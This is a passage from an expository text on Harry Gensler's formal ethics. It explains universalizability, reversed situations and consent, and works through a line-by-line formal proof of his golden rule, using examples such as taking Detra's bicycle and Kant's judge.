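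F can't be an evaluative property, because that would make the principle empty. If obligatoriness is an objective property and F could be that property, the "ought" formula would mean only that whatever is obligatory is obligatory. Don Locke made a similar complaint about Hare's version. LeMasters reports Locke's view that "This is good" implies only that everything with some property is good, where having that property logically entails being good. If the only such properties are themselves evaluative, this is trivial. In Gensler's formula, by contrast, F must be non-evaluative and needn't entail anything moral.

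Some philosophers think moral properties are natural properties, so for them the line between evaluative and non-evaluative is blurred. Gensler suggests that they require F to be empirical rather than non-evaluative, which makes little difference to how the principle works.

### Why the formula needs ■

Suppose we leave ■ out:

(R!A ⊃ (∃F)(F!A • (X)(FX ⊃ RX)))

The quantifier (X) now covers only acts in the actual world. Real acts differ in countless details, so we can make F detailed enough that only your theft of Pat's computer has it. Then "Every act with F is all right" follows from "This theft is all right", and you can satisfy the formula without judging any other act. The problem comes from ⊃, since (F!A ⊃ O!A) is true whenever act A lacks F. A tall man can accept "If I am short, people ought to beat me up" for the same reason.

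Logical necessity is too strong for the universalizability formula. □(F!A ⊃ O!A) means that it is self-contradictory for act A to have F and not be obligatory. Let F be the property of maximizing pleasure. Someone who denies that we ought always to maximize pleasure may be mistaken, but hasn't contradicted themselves. If we put □ in the formula, every true "ought" would follow logically from some non-evaluative description of the act. This would contradict Hume's thesis that no "ought" follows from an "is".

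■ means "in every possible world that has the same basic moral principles as the actual world". Gensler calls these hypothetical worlds, and the facts can vary between them. So if maximizing pleasure is what makes acts obligatory, ■(F!A ⊃ O!A) is true even when act A doesn't in fact maximize pleasure. Utilitarianism.net's *Richard Hare* compares moral statements to necessary ones, such as the statement that no prime number other than three is divisible by three. Gensler needs only the absence of exceptions from this comparison, and ■ expresses that without implying that moral principles are necessary in the way arithmetic is.

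### Complete descriptions and reversed situations

To compare an act with its mirror image, Gensler needs a way to refer to everything about it at once. F*!A means that F is the complete description of act A in universal terms. It is short for this:

(F!A • (G)(G!A ⊃ □(X)(FX ⊃ GX)))

F is a complete description of act A when A has F and, for every universal property G that A has, it is logically necessary that any act with F also has G. The □ is appropriate here because a description entails its own parts. If F includes "theft of a new computer from a neighbour", then no act could fit F without being a theft. Nobody could write out a complete description, which may be infinitely long, but the logic requires only that one exist.

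The rules for universalizability, hypothetical cases and complete descriptions are as follows:

| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| G5 | From R!A, write (∃F)(F!A • ■(X)(FX ⊃ RX)). |
| G6 | From O!A, write (∃F)(F!A • ■(X)(FX ⊃ OX)). |
| G7 | From ■A, write A in the same world or in any hypothetical world that depends on it. |
| G8 | From ∼■A, write ∼A in a new hypothetical world. |
| G9 | Exchange ■A and □A when A is purely descriptive. |
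| G10 | Exchange F*!A and its longer definition. |
| G11 | Write (X)(∃F)F*X, meaning that every act has a complete description, on any line. |

G9 makes sense because hypothetical worlds hold only moral principles fixed, and these put no limit on what the facts might be.

*Formal Ethics* illustrates a reversed situation with a version of the Good Samaritan. While out jogging, you pass a man whom robbers have beaten and left for dead. You could run back and phone for help, but you are busy and don't want to get involved, and you tell yourself it is all right not to help. In the exactly reversed situation, you and the man swap all your universal properties.

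| | Actual situation | Exactly reversed situation |
|---|---|---|
| You | jogging, in a hurry, blue-eyed | beaten and robbed, in need of a doctor, brown-eyed |
| The man | beaten and robbed, in need of a doctor, brown-eyed | jogging, in a hurry, blue-eyed |
| Past relations, if any | he once helped you | you once helped him |

After the exchange, the man's failure to help you has the same complete description as your failure to help him. The exchange includes beliefs and preferences, which can affect how someone ought to be treated. For example, if you plan dinner for a vegetarian, you have to imagine being a guest with their views about meat.

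The reversed-situation corollary applies universalizability to such a pair:

(R!Aux ⊃ (∃F)(F*!Aux • ■(F!Axu ⊃ R!Axu)))

If it is all right for you to do A to X, then your act has a complete description F, and it is also all right for X to do A to you in any actual or hypothetical case where that act fits F. In the proof below, G is whatever property makes your act all right, and H is a hypothetical world.

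| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | actual | R!Aux | assumption: it is all right for you to do A to X |
| 2 | actual | G!Aux | from 1, by G5 |
| 3 | actual | ■(X)(GX ⊃ RX) | from 1, by G5 |
| 4 | actual | F*!Aux | by G11 |
| 5 | actual | □(X)(FX ⊃ GX) | from 2 and 4, by G10 |
| 6 | actual | ∼■(F!Axu ⊃ R!Axu) | second assumption: the reversed act might fit F and not be all right |
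| 7 | H | F!Axu | from 6, by G8 |
| 8 | H | ∼R!Axu | from 6, by G8 |
| 9 | H | G!Axu | from 5 and 7 |
| 10 | H | R!Axu | from 3 and 9, by G7 |
| 11 | actual | ■(F!Axu ⊃ R!Axu) | 8 contradicts 10, so reject 6 |

The corollary follows from lines 4 and 11. The proof works because the complete description includes G, whatever G is. Any act that fits the description therefore also has G, so you can use the corollary without knowing what makes your act all right.

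The jogger will probably find that he thinks it would be wrong for the other man to run past him, so he has to change one of his two opinions. Other cases are less obvious. A driver who passes a hitchhiker may remember long, miserable waits by the road, but may also know that hitchhikers sometimes rob people. The corollary requires the driver to give the same verdict on the reversed case, and so to think about the choice from the hitchhiker's side as well, but it doesn't settle whether to stop.

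### Whether a breach is a self-contradiction

Gensler's restriction on G5 and G6 blocks a proof that universalizability is logically necessary. For the proof, we would assume that universalizability fails in some possible world, W, where act A is all right but no universal property makes it so. G5 would supply the missing property and give us a contradiction, but Gensler forbids the use of G5 and G6 in W or in any world we reach through it.

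The rules do apply in belief worlds, which is enough to prove a norm of impartiality:

∼(!u:R!A • ∼!u:(∃F)(F!A • ■(X)(FX ⊃ RX)))

If you are to believe that act A is all right, but not that some universal property makes every act that has it all right, then your belief world contains both R!A and the denial of what follows from it by G5. So the system forbids this combination of attitudes without implying that anyone who has it is contradicting themselves.

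Hare, as Gale notes in *Hare's Error*, thought that they were, because he took universality to be part of what "ought" means.

Whether he was right depends on what moral words mean, which Gensler wants to leave open. If "ought to be done" means "has F" for some universal property F, a breach of universalizability is self-contradictory. The same holds if it means "God wills it", provided that "God" is short for a non-evaluative description, such as "the supremely powerful, knowing and loving creator", and isn't a proper name. An emotivist could reach a similar view by treating moral approval as a feeling about kinds of acts. Someone who rejects all these views might still value impartiality because it helps people settle disputes, or might just want to be fair. With the restriction, all these people can use G5 and G6.

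Gensler also has a more technical reason, which is that prescriptivity and universalizability can't both be logical necessities. If Hare's Law is an entailment, "Do A" entails "A is all right". If universalizability were an entailment too, "A is all right" would entail that every exactly similar act is all right. So the bare command "Take Detra's bicycle" would entail a moral verdict on everyone who takes a bicycle in exactly similar circumstances, which seems far too much for a command to entail. Since Gensler's standard rules make Hare's Law an entailment, universalizability has to be something weaker.

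### Triviality and tailored exemptions

Critics have long doubted that the principle is useful. If it covers only exactly similar acts, no two real acts qualify. If it covers acts that are similar in relevant respects, we need to know which respects are relevant. *The Universalizability Dilemma* (Rabinowicz 1979) quotes the philosopher John Hospers, who complained that until someone answers this question, "the rule gives us no clear guidance".

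The objection about exact similarity would succeed against the formula without ■. With ■, the principle also covers hypothetical acts, and we can always imagine one that exactly matches a real one. A real case can sometimes provide a more vivid comparison. If a stranger once refused to help you after a similar attack and you think that was wrong, that judgment already conflicts with running past the beaten man. But close matches like this are rare, and if the earlier case is less similar, you can deny that the similarity is relevant. You can't do this with an imagined reversal, because it matches the real case exactly.

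People can also look for a property that exempts them, like the thief who kept adding conditions to a permission to steal. Gensler imagines a king who is the only person with six toes and who says "It's all right for me to kill you but wrong for you to kill me, because I have six toes." Everyone has some property that no one else has. Gensler was the third person to walk the thousand-mile Ice Age Trail in Wisconsin, and someone with an uneventful life could cite the number of hairs on their head on each of their first thousand days. Hare's reply to the thief also works against the king, since hardly any king would agree that the other person could kill him if that person had the six toes instead.

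Locke's version of the objection uses a name instead of toes. In LeMasters's summary, Nimrod Q. Poindexter says that he should rule because people named Nimrod Q. Poindexter ought to rule. Locke argued that Hare can dismiss this reason only by calling it morally irrelevant, which brings a moral judgment into what was supposed to be logic. But Hare can instead ask whether Poindexter accepts that someone else should rule him if that person had the name and he didn't.

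A supporter of the divine right of kings, Locke's other example, might well accept the reversed case. The principle "Whoever has God's authority to rule ought to rule" applies to only one person at a time, but it is universal, and a loyal subject can hold it consistently. So universalizability doesn't refute the divine right of kings.

Gensler recalls the biblical prophets who had to criticize kings for their crimes. Since doing this directly was dangerous, a prophet would describe someone else who had done the same thing, wait for the king to condemn the man without realizing that he was judging his own conduct, and then tell the king that he had condemned himself. To avoid that conclusion, the king would have to find a real difference between the two cases that he would count equally in the other man's favour if their situations were reversed.

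### Which properties matter

Gensler never lists the morally relevant properties, but he does define relevant similarity. Two acts are relevantly similar if they share a set of universal properties that settles their moral status regardless of their other properties. Calling two acts relevantly similar is therefore a moral claim, and often a complicated one.

The film *Babe*, about the athlete Babe Didrikson Zaharias, shows how people can use the idea without a list. Zaharias had cancer and was too frightened to have the operation that could save her. Her husband arranged for her to talk to another woman facing the same choice, and Zaharias told the woman to be brave and have the operation. She now believed that she shouldn't have the operation, that the other woman should, and that their cases were relevantly similar. These beliefs couldn't all be true. She could have denied the similarity,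 but she couldn't think of any difference that would justify one operation and not the other, so she decided to have hers.

When people disagree about what is relevant, Gensler recommends exchanging every universal property, or at least every property that anyone thinks might matter. This answers Hospers for imagined reversals, because the relevant properties are sure to be among those exchanged. But when we compare two real cases, we still have to decide which differences count, and we can't use the formal system to do that.

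Because any universal property may count, the formula also allows "Treat all black people badly, just because their skin is black". Gensler thinks this may be an advantage. A racist would reject any moral premise we offered against the principle, but has to answer questions about whether they apply it consistently. For instance, should we treat black albinos well, and white sunbathers badly if their tans are dark enough? Gensler also borrows Hare's question of whether, if a microbe turned all white people black and all black people white, the two groups should swap treatment.

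Gensler also quotes Abraham Lincoln, who warned in 1854 that if lighter skin gives a person the right to enslave someone darker, you must be a slave to the first man you meet with fairer skin than yours. Few racists will accept this. But one might reply that skin colour wasn't the real reason and that they are still looking for it, and universalizability gives us no way to make them stop.

### Judgments that seem to bind only one person

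Besides Sartre's student and the pacifist, MacIntyre discusses Captain Oates, the Antarctic explorer who walked out into a blizzard to give his companions a better chance of survival. MacIntyre thinks it makes no sense to say that Oates merely did what he ought to have done, because his sacrifice went beyond duty. LeMasters replies that if Oates did think "I ought to go", he had to think the same about anyone in a relevantly similar position.

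The distinction between O and R gives a simpler answer. If the sacrifice went beyond duty, it was all right for Oates to go and all right for him to stay. Universalizing these judgments implies that anyone in his position may go or stay, so it doesn't make heroism a duty.

Gilbert Meilaender's example is harder to answer this way. His *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me* (1980) accepts universalizability for a limited part of morality, chiefly strict duties, but argues that elsewhere it takes away our freedom to choose a way of life that is distinctively ours. An ascetic might want to say "I can't allow myself such indulgences, but I don't condemn them in others." In Gensler's system, giving up meat twice a week commits the ascetic only to believing that it is all right to do so. If he has taken a vow, he can also say "I ought to", because this extends only to others who have taken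 one. But if he thinks he has a calling that nothing about him explains, he has to give up either universalizability or the word "ought".

In "The Universalizability of Moral Judgements" (1965), Peter Winch gives an example in which the person judging does say "ought". In Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, a young sailor strikes and kills an officer who has falsely accused him of mutiny. Captain Vere believes that Budd is morally innocent, but concludes that he must apply naval law, and Budd hangs. Winch thinks that he himself would have found it morally impossible to condemn Budd. Yet he thinks that he and Vere could each be right about what he himself ought to do, and he doesn't conclude that their situations would have differed in any relevant way.

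One reply is that Vere and Winch differ in character, and character is a universal property. Each man's judgment would then extend to everyone like him. Locke made a similar point about a version of Sartre's student who says that each person ought to do whatever they sincerely believe they ought to do. This principle is universal, even though it requires people in otherwise identical situations to act differently. The reply saves the formula, but if sincerely reaching a conclusion can be the property that makes an act right, universalizability rules out very little.

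Gensler's followers could instead say that hanging Budd and sparing him were both all right, but that neither man was right to think he ought to act as he did. This is consistent, but it rejects what Winch finds most important, that each man faces a demand and not just an option. Gensler assumes universalizability without proving it, so the logic can't show that Winch is wrong, only what follows for people who accept the principle.

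### Taking another person's place

The corollary also assumes that it makes sense to imagine being in someone else's exact place. Philosophy Now's *The Not So Golden Rule* argues that this is impossible and that we should therefore reject any golden rule that requires it, including Gensler's. Locke had raised the same difficulty for Hare with an example from C. C. W. Taylor. A white South African who thinks whites should govern blacks is supposed to imagine being black, but Locke denied that one person can fully imagine having another's background and inclinations.

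LeMasters answers that Hare only requires the white South African, like the creditor B, to give his present opinion of the imagined case. He doesn't have to become another person or see the world entirely as that person does. He can give his opinion with an incomplete picture of the other person's life, though he may give the wrong answer if the picture is too poor.

But part of Locke's objection concerns what is possible, not how well people can imagine it. If there is no possible world in which you occupy X's place, then ■(F!Axu ⊃ R!Axu) is automatically true, because X's act towards you cannot fit the description. The corollary would still hold, but it would be useless.

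Gensler accepts this result for rocks. He thinks a person is essentially a centre of actual or potential experience, so he couldn't have been an unconscious rock. This view still allows that a white person could have been black, or that someone who believes the earth is round could have believed it is flat. The exactly reversed situation also doesn't require you to have had X's parents. A description without proper names mentions only what the parents are like, so yours could have been just like X's.

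The exactly reversed situation may not be a different situation at all. In both, a blue-eyed jogger in a hurry runs past a beaten man with brown eyes, and every other universal property and relation is the same. They differ only in which of the two is you. Leibniz held that no two distinct things are exactly alike, and if that also applies to possible situations, there is only one situation here. Someone who uses exact reversals therefore has to reject Leibniz's view of possible situations and accept that two of them can differ only in who has which role. According to a reviewer, Rabinowicz's *Universalizability* uses possible worlds to work out how the moral principle is related to "Leibnizianism" of this kind.

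Gensler instead proposes exchanging only the properties that might be relevant. You can keep your eye colour and imagine being the man the robbers have beaten. This situation differs from the actual one in ordinary ways, so it avoids the puzzle about Leibniz, but we must again decide which properties to exchange.

Gensler also corrects a smaller confusion. The sentence "It would be all right for this unconscious man not to help you" seems to require imagining a man who is both unconscious and out jogging. Gensler instead asks whether it would be all right for you to go without help in an exactly similar situation, a question that doesn't mention the other person.

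None of these arguments requires the other party to be human. If it is all right for you to step on X, then it would be all right for someone to step on you if you were in X's exact place. Gensler's proof of this is the same whether X is a friend, a stranger, a dog or a stone. The conclusion is trivial only for the stone, because you couldn't be in its place.

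## The wording and formal proof of the golden rule

The reversed-situation corollary compares your judgment about your act with your judgment about the same act done to you, while the golden rule compares your act with what you are willing to let others do to you. The rule is usually worded "Treat others as you want to be treated". Gensler thinks this loose wording invites objections, which have led many academics to dismiss the rule. He rewords the rule to answer them and then proves the new version.

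### From the literal rule to a consistency rule

Taken literally, the usual wording means "If you want X to do A to you, do A to X":

(u:!Axu ⊃ !Aux)

This literal golden rule is often good advice. If you want Lucy to be kind to you, you should be kind to her, and if you want Adam not to rob you, you shouldn't rob him. But it doesn't account for differences between people. Suppose your father is hard of hearing and you aren't. You don't want him to raise his voice to you, so under the literal rule you shouldn't raise yours to him. Similarly, if a patient wants a doctor to take out his appendix, the patient must take out the doctor's appendix.

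Both absurdities disappear when you imagine yourself in the other person's situation. You want people to speak up in a situation where you are hard of hearing, so you can speak up when you talk to your father. The patient, imagining himself as the doctor, doesn't want his healthy appendix removed by a sick person who knows no medicine.

Even with a same-situation clause, the literal rule has another fault: its if-then form requires you to treat others a certain way whenever you have the corresponding desire about your own treatment, however misguided that desire is. Gensler therefore uses a don't-combine form: "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." *The Golden Rule*, a chapter of *Formal Ethics*, states the theorem in the same words. This consistency golden rule forbids doing something to another person while being unwilling to have them do it to you in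 the same situation. You can comply by not doing it or by becoming willing.

The word "only" limits what the rule requires. You might consent to a neighbour waking you at five to go running, but the rule doesn't require you to wake the neighbour. It does cover failures to act, because A can be an omission. The jogger who runs past the beaten man breaks the rule if he objects to being left there himself in the same situation.

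### Willing now and willing then

Gensler imagines having a two-year-old son, Will, who keeps putting his fingers into electrical outlets. Nothing else has stopped him, so Gensler considers punishing him. If Gensler were in Will's place, knowing nothing about electricity, he wouldn't want to be punished. The golden rule might therefore seem to forbid the punishment.

But the rule concerns what Gensler is willing to accept now. He is now willing that, if he were in Will's situation, his parents punish him, because the punishment would probably save his life. He could add that he is grateful to his own parents for doing this, even though he wasn't pleased at the time. Let S mean "you are in Will's situation" and P mean "your parents punish you". The two readings differ in scope, that is, in how much of the sentence falls under the attitude:

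| Formula | Translation |
|---|---|
| u:(S ⊃ !P) | You now want your parents to punish you if you are in Will's situation. |
| (S ⊃ u:!P) | If you are in Will's situation, you want your parents to punish you. |

Gensler's rule uses the first reading. The second would require you to do whatever the other person wants. You would have to buy overpriced goods from a salesperson who wanted to sell them, and you couldn't fail a student who did no work or defend yourself against an attacker.

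Gensler thinks a famous objection rests on the same confusion. In a footnote to *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant considers a negative version of the rule, which tells you not to do to others what you don't want them to do to you. He denies that it can be a basic moral principle, partly because a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who punishes him. Gensler imagines the criminal telling the judge, "You wouldn't want to go to jail if you were in my place, so you can't send me there." The judge can reply, "I'm now willing that, if I were a dangerous criminal like you, someone send me to jail."

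This reply works only if the judge is sincere. In Hare's example, the creditor B also considers sending someone to jail, but he can't sincerely accept being jailed for his own debt. The judge may dread prison just as much, yet still accept that society should lock up dangerous criminals, including himself if he were one. If the sentence were so harsh that the judge couldn't accept it for himself, the rule would count against passing it, and the criminal would have a good argument.

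Kant has two other objections in the same footnote. The first is that the rule provides no basis for duties to oneself. Some of Gensler's variants below address this objection. The second is that the rule provides no basis for duties of love, because many people would gladly go without others' help if they didn't have to help anyone. Gensler's wording makes it harder to refuse help consistently, because a comfortable person has to consent to going without help in the situation of someone who badly needs it. But a person who sincerely consents even to that doesn't break the rule by refusing to help, so Kant is right that the golden rule can't establish a duty to help by itself.

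### The bicycle argument as a chain

The argument about Detra's bicycle connects your act with your consent through two moral beliefs:

| Attitude | What commits you to it |
|---|---|
| You act to take Detra's bicycle. | |
| You believe that it is all right for you to take it. | conscientiousness |
| You believe that it would be all right for Detra to take yours in the same situation. | impartiality |
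| You consent to Detra taking yours in the same situation. | conscientiousness |

Suppose you have the attitude in the top row but not the one in the bottom row. Then somewhere in the table you have one attitude but lack the next. A norm of conscientiousness or impartiality forbids that combination, so you are inconsistent whatever you think about the morality of theft.

Belief logic can already prove the norm that connects the first two rows, and the reversed-situation corollary connects the second row to the third. To reach the last row, Gensler needs a notation for consent.

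### Consent as a permissive

Gensler writes M!A for "A may be done". In ordinary English this could be another way of saying that A is all right, but here it belongs with the imperatives and expresses the speaker's consent. He calls such formulas permissives. u:M!Axu means that you accept "X may do A to me", or in other words that you consent to X doing it. A permissive is weaker than a command:

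| Formula | Translation | Attitude of someone who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| M!A | A may be done. | consent |
| !A | Do A. | wanting or acting |
| ∼M∼!A | A may not be omitted. | demand |

You can consistently consent both to an act and to its omission, as when you tell a guest that they may stay for dinner or leave. Consent here is an inner attitude. If you consent to an act, you can't inwardly object to it, but you don't have to favour or welcome it.

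The new rule, G1, connects "all right" with consent:

**G1**: from R!A, write M!A.

If you think it is all right for Detra to take your bicycle, G1 and the belief rules commit you to consenting to it. By contraposition, if you object to an act, you are committed to thinking it wrong.

The step in G1 from "all right" to consent is plausible only because consent is a weak attitude. Gensler borrows a chess example from the philosopher Tom Carson. You don't want your opponent to beat you, but you don't object if they play fairly, though you do object to cheating. If G1 led from "all right" to wanting, then thinking it all right for your opponent to win would commit you to wanting them to win. If it led from "all right" to "Do A", anyone who thought it all right either to take a walk or to stay at home would have to accept commands to do both. The golden rule therefore has "consent" where the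 usual wording has "want". A person who applies it has to distinguish disliking something from objecting to it, and the logic doesn't provide a way to do this.

Consent also commits you to believing that the act is all right. To prove this, Gensler needs permission worlds. Each contains the facts and moral judgments of the world it depends on, plus a set of imperatives that the permissives in that world jointly allow. Rule G3 lets us move from M!A to !A in a new permission world P. Rule G4 lets us copy factual and moral judgments from P back to the original world.

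| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | actual | M!A | assumption: A may be done |
| 2 | P | !A | from 1, by G3 |
| 3 | P | ∼R!A | second assumption: A is not all right |
| 4 | P | O∼!A | from 3 |
| 5 | P | ∼!A | from 4, by Hare's Law |
| 6 | P | R!A | 2 contradicts 5, so reject 3 |
| 7 | actual | R!A | from 6, by G4 |

So R!A ("A is all right") and M!A ("A may be done") entail each other. They still differ in kind, because only the first is true or false. Accepting it means believing something, while accepting M!A means willing something.

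### The theorem

The golden rule now fits on one line:

∼(!u:!Aux • ∼!u:(∃F)(F*!Aux • ■(F!Axu ⊃ M!Axu)))

Here is what each part means, with A as taking a bicycle and X as Detra:

| Part | General meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| ∼(... • ...) | Don't combine the following. | Don't combine the following. |
| !u:!Aux | acting to do A to X | acting to take Detra's bicycle |
| ∼!u:(...) | not accepting what follows | not accepting what follows |
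| (∃F)(F*!Aux • ...) | My doing A to X has some complete universal description F, and ... | My taking Detra's bicycle has a complete description, and ... |
| ■(F!Axu ⊃ M!Axu) | in every actual or hypothetical case, if X's doing A to me fits F, X may do A to me. | in any case where Detra's taking my bicycle fits that description, she may take it. |

The second !u: comes before the description of the imagined case, so the formula is about your present attitude to that case. If we moved the attitude inside, as in ■(F!Axu ⊃ u:M!Axu), the formula would be about what you would consent to in Detra's place. On that reading, the golden rule would stop Gensler from punishing little Will.

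### The proof

The proof takes 35 lines. It assumes that you are to do what the theorem forbids and then derives a contradiction in what you accept. In the tables, u is your belief world and uH is a hypothetical world that depends on u. C stands for the complete description of your act, which Gensler writes as H.

| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | actual | (!u:!Aux • ∼!u:(∃F)(F*!Aux • ■(F!Axu ⊃ M!Axu))) | assumption |
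| 2 | actual | !u:!Aux | from 1 |
| 3 | actual | ∼!u:(∃F)(F*!Aux • ■(F!Axu ⊃ M!Axu)) | from 1 |
| 4 | u | ∼(∃F)(F*!Aux • ■(F!Axu ⊃ M!Axu)) | from 3, by B– |
| 5 | u | !Aux | from 2, by B+ |

The belief rules put both halves of the assumption into one world. Line 5 is your imperative to yourself, "Take Detra's bicycle". Line 4 amounts to "Detra may not take my bicycle in an exactly similar situation".

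The next lines take us from the act to the judgment that it is all right.

| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | u | ∼R!Aux | second assumption |
| 7 | u | O∼!Aux | from 6 |
| 8 | u | ∼!Aux | from 7, by Hare's Law |
| 9 | u | R!Aux | 5 contradicts 8, so reject 6 |

These lines repeat the earlier proof that acting commits you to thinking that your act is all right. So your belief world contains "It is all right for me to take Detra's bicycle".

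Universalizability applies to this judgment:

| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | u | (∃F)(F!Aux • ■(X)(FX ⊃ RX)) | from 9, by G5 |
| 11 | u | (G!Aux • ■(X)(GX ⊃ RX)) | from 10 |
| 12 | u | G!Aux | from 11 |
| 13 | u | ■(X)(GX ⊃ RX) | from 11 |

G is whatever universal property makes your act all right. For example, G might be that you badly need a bicycle and the owner hardly ever rides hers. Line 13 extends this judgment to every act with G, including imaginary ones.

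To be sure that the reversed act has G too, Gensler uses the complete description.

| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | u | (X)(∃F)F*X | by G11 |
| 15 | u | (∃F)F*!Aux | from 14 |
| 16 | u | C*!Aux | from 15 |
| 17 | u | (C!Aux • (F)(F!Aux ⊃ □(X)(CX ⊃ FX))) | from 16, by G10 |
| 18 | u | C!Aux | from 17 |
| 19 | u | (F)(F!Aux ⊃ □(X)(CX ⊃ FX)) | from 17 |
| 20 | u | (G!Aux ⊃ □(X)(CX ⊃ GX)) | from 19 |
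| 21 | u | □(X)(CX ⊃ GX) | from 12 and 20 |

As in the proof of the reversed-situation corollary, the complete description C includes G, so any act that fits C must have G. Line 18 is only the claim that your act fits its own description, and the rest of the proof doesn't depend on it.

Next, the proof goes back to your refusal to consent.

| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | u | (F)∼(F*!Aux • ■(F!Axu ⊃ M!Axu)) | from 4 |
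| 23 | u | ∼(C*!Aux • ■(C!Axu ⊃ M!Axu)) | from 22 |
| 24 | u | ∼■(C!Axu ⊃ M!Axu) | from 16 and 23 |
| 25 | uH | ∼(C!Axu ⊃ M!Axu) | from 24, by G8 |
| 26 | uH | C!Axu | from 25 |
| 27 | uH | ∼M!Axu | from 25 |

By line 4, no complete description guarantees that Detra may take your bicycle whenever her act fits it. Since C is complete, there must be a case where her act fits C but she may not take the bicycle. By G8, we can introduce a hypothetical world for that case. In that world, Detra is in exactly the situation you were in, since she needs a bicycle and you hardly ever ride yours.

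| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | uH | (X)(CX ⊃ GX) | from 21 |
| 29 | uH | (C!Axu ⊃ G!Axu) | from 28 |
| 30 | uH | G!Axu | from 26 and 29 |
| 31 | uH | (X)(GX ⊃ RX) | by G7, from 13 |
| 32 | uH | (G!Axu ⊃ R!Axu) | from 31 |
| 33 | uH | R!Axu | from 30 and 32 |
| 34 | uH | M!Axu | from 33, by G1 |
| 35 | actual | ∼(!u:!Aux • ∼!u:(∃F)(F*!Aux • ■(F!Axu ⊃ M!Axu))) | 27 contradicts 34, so reject 1 |

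Line 28 holds because whatever is logically necessary is true in every possible world, including hypothetical ones. Detra's act fits C, so it has G. G7 lets us use the principle from line 13 that acts with G are all right, and G1 turns "It is all right for Detra to take my bicycle" into "Detra may take my bicycle". This contradicts line 27, "Detra may not take my bicycle". Both are permissives, so the contradiction is between two things that you will.

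The proof uses B– and B+ only once each, so the contradiction depends on just two of your attitudes. Like the conscientiousness proofs, it therefore still works if we weaken the ideal of consistency to deal with lotteries.

### What fails without each premise

If we take away one of the three main premises and keep the others, the proof breaks down and some form of golden-rule violation becomes consistent:

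| Missing premise | Line that fails | What you could then do consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Hare's Law | 8 | Take Detra's bicycle while thinking it wrong, and object to her taking yours. |
| Universalizability (G5) | 10 | Think it all right for you to take hers but wrong for her to take yours in the same situation. |
| "All right" entails consent (G1) | 34 | Think it would be all right for her to take yours, but object to it anyway. |

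If we drop Hare's Law and start instead from the belief that the act is all right, the proof still works from line 9 onwards. The result is a golden rule for moral judgments, "Don't think it all right to do A to X unless you consent to X doing A to you in the same situation". This rule applies to a thief who defends the theft, but not to one who admits that it is wrong or has no opinion.

The other rules can't replace G5. Without it, you can still derive "I may take Detra's bicycle" from "Take Detra's bicycle", but no rule extends a permissive from one case to similar cases. Only judgments about what is all right, or what ought to be done, extend in this way. Stealing therefore commits a thief to consenting to a similar theft only through a moral judgment.

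If we drop G1, the proof still reaches line 33, so someone who takes the bicycle must still believe that the reversed theft would be all right. But this tests only beliefs, so a thief could pass by sincerely saying, "I suppose it would be all right for her to take mine", while still condemning the idea inwardly.

Without G10 and G11, lines 1 to 13 would still lead to a contradiction if we replaced F* with F in the theorem. But we would then have proved only the weaker result that you must consent to the reversed act in every case where it has some universal property of your act. This result is hard to apply because you may not know which property matters. The complete description avoids this problem because it includes all the act's universal properties.

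Readers who reject Hare's Law as an entailment can use its weaker version, ■(O!A ⊃ !A), together with a matching principle for consent, ■(R!A ⊃ M!A). Gensler says the proof works with these too. The consent principle needs ■ because the proof applies it in a hypothetical world at line 34.

Gensler leaves open why you ought to be consistent. He suggests that consistency might be the first duty of a rational being, or that people might want it because inconsistency lowers their self-respect and brings social penalties.

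### Universal law and other variants

Gensler proves two related theorems in the same way. The norm of impartiality takes only seven lines, because G5 by itself contradicts the refusal to judge similar acts alike. The other theorem is a formula of universal law. It forbids you to do anything that you aren't willing for anyone to do in the same situation, whatever time or person you imagine:

∼(!u:!Au • ∼!u:(∃F)(F*!Au • ■(X)(FX ⊃ MX)))

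!Au doesn't mention a victim, and MX covers every act that fits the description, whoever does it and whoever suffers it. The proof is two lines longer than the one for the golden rule because it has to pick out an act that fits C but that you don't permit, and Detra's taking your bicycle is no longer the only possibility. The rest of the argument is the same. If you consent to every act that fits the description, you consent to Detra's act too, so the golden rule is a special case of this formula.

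Other special cases let you imagine someone you care about as the victim when imagining yourself isn't enough. If d is your daughter and z is anyone else, we replace (F!Axu ⊃ M!Axu) with (F!Azd ⊃ M!Azd). You then have to consent to someone taking your daughter's bicycle in the same situation, which may be harder than consenting to someone taking yours.

When an act affects several people, you have to satisfy the golden rule towards each of them. Kant's judge, for example, has to consider the criminal's future victims as well as the criminal. A judge who objects to the idea of being jailed in the criminal's situation may also object to the idea of someone letting the criminal go when the judge is in a victim's situation. If so, the judge can't consistently jail the criminal or let the criminal go until one of these attitudes changes.

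Gensler also has variants that test what you want or believe. For example, you shouldn't want Bob to take Detra's bicycle unless you consent to his taking yours in the same situation.

Two variants concern how you treat yourself. In one, you imagine suffering now the future consequences of what you are doing. Someone who keeps putting off the dentist can imagine having a toothache today because of an earlier delay, and ask whether they consent to that delay. In the other, you imagine someone you care about harming themselves as you are harming yourself. A heavy smoker might imagine their daughter smoking just as much.

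These variants partly answer Kant's objection about duties to oneself. When you are both the agent and the victim, the basic golden rule only requires you to consent to what you are already doing, so it rules out little. The test is harder to pass if you imagine your daughter in your place. But a smoker who would consent to his daughter's smoking still passes, so the variant doesn't prove that people have a duty to themselves to stop.

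Gensler says his formula of universal law resembles Kant's, but doesn't claim that Kant meant exactly the same thing. A crude version of Kant's formula would be "Don't do A unless you want everyone to do A", which forbids you to become a doctor unless you want everyone to become one. Gensler's formula avoids this problem because it requires only that you consent to anyone doing A in the same situation. You can consent to anyone with your talents and opportunities becoming a doctor without wanting them all to become one.

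Kant's formula tests maxims by what a person *can* will, while Gensler's tests acts, under their complete descriptions, by what the person actually consents to. The difference shows up in Kant's example of someone who needs money and borrows it by promising to repay, knowing that he won't. Kant argues that if everyone in financial trouble did this, nobody would believe such promises, so making one would be pointless.

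In Gensler's test, people go on believing promises. The complete description of the borrower's act includes his living among people who generally trust each other's word, so every case he has to consider has this feature too. If he fails the test, he fails because he objects to someone deceiving him in this way when he is the lender. A borrower who sincerely didn't object to false promises in any such case would pass Gensler's test, but his maxim would still fail Kant's.

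## Fanatics, flawed wishes and Hare's argument for utilitarianism

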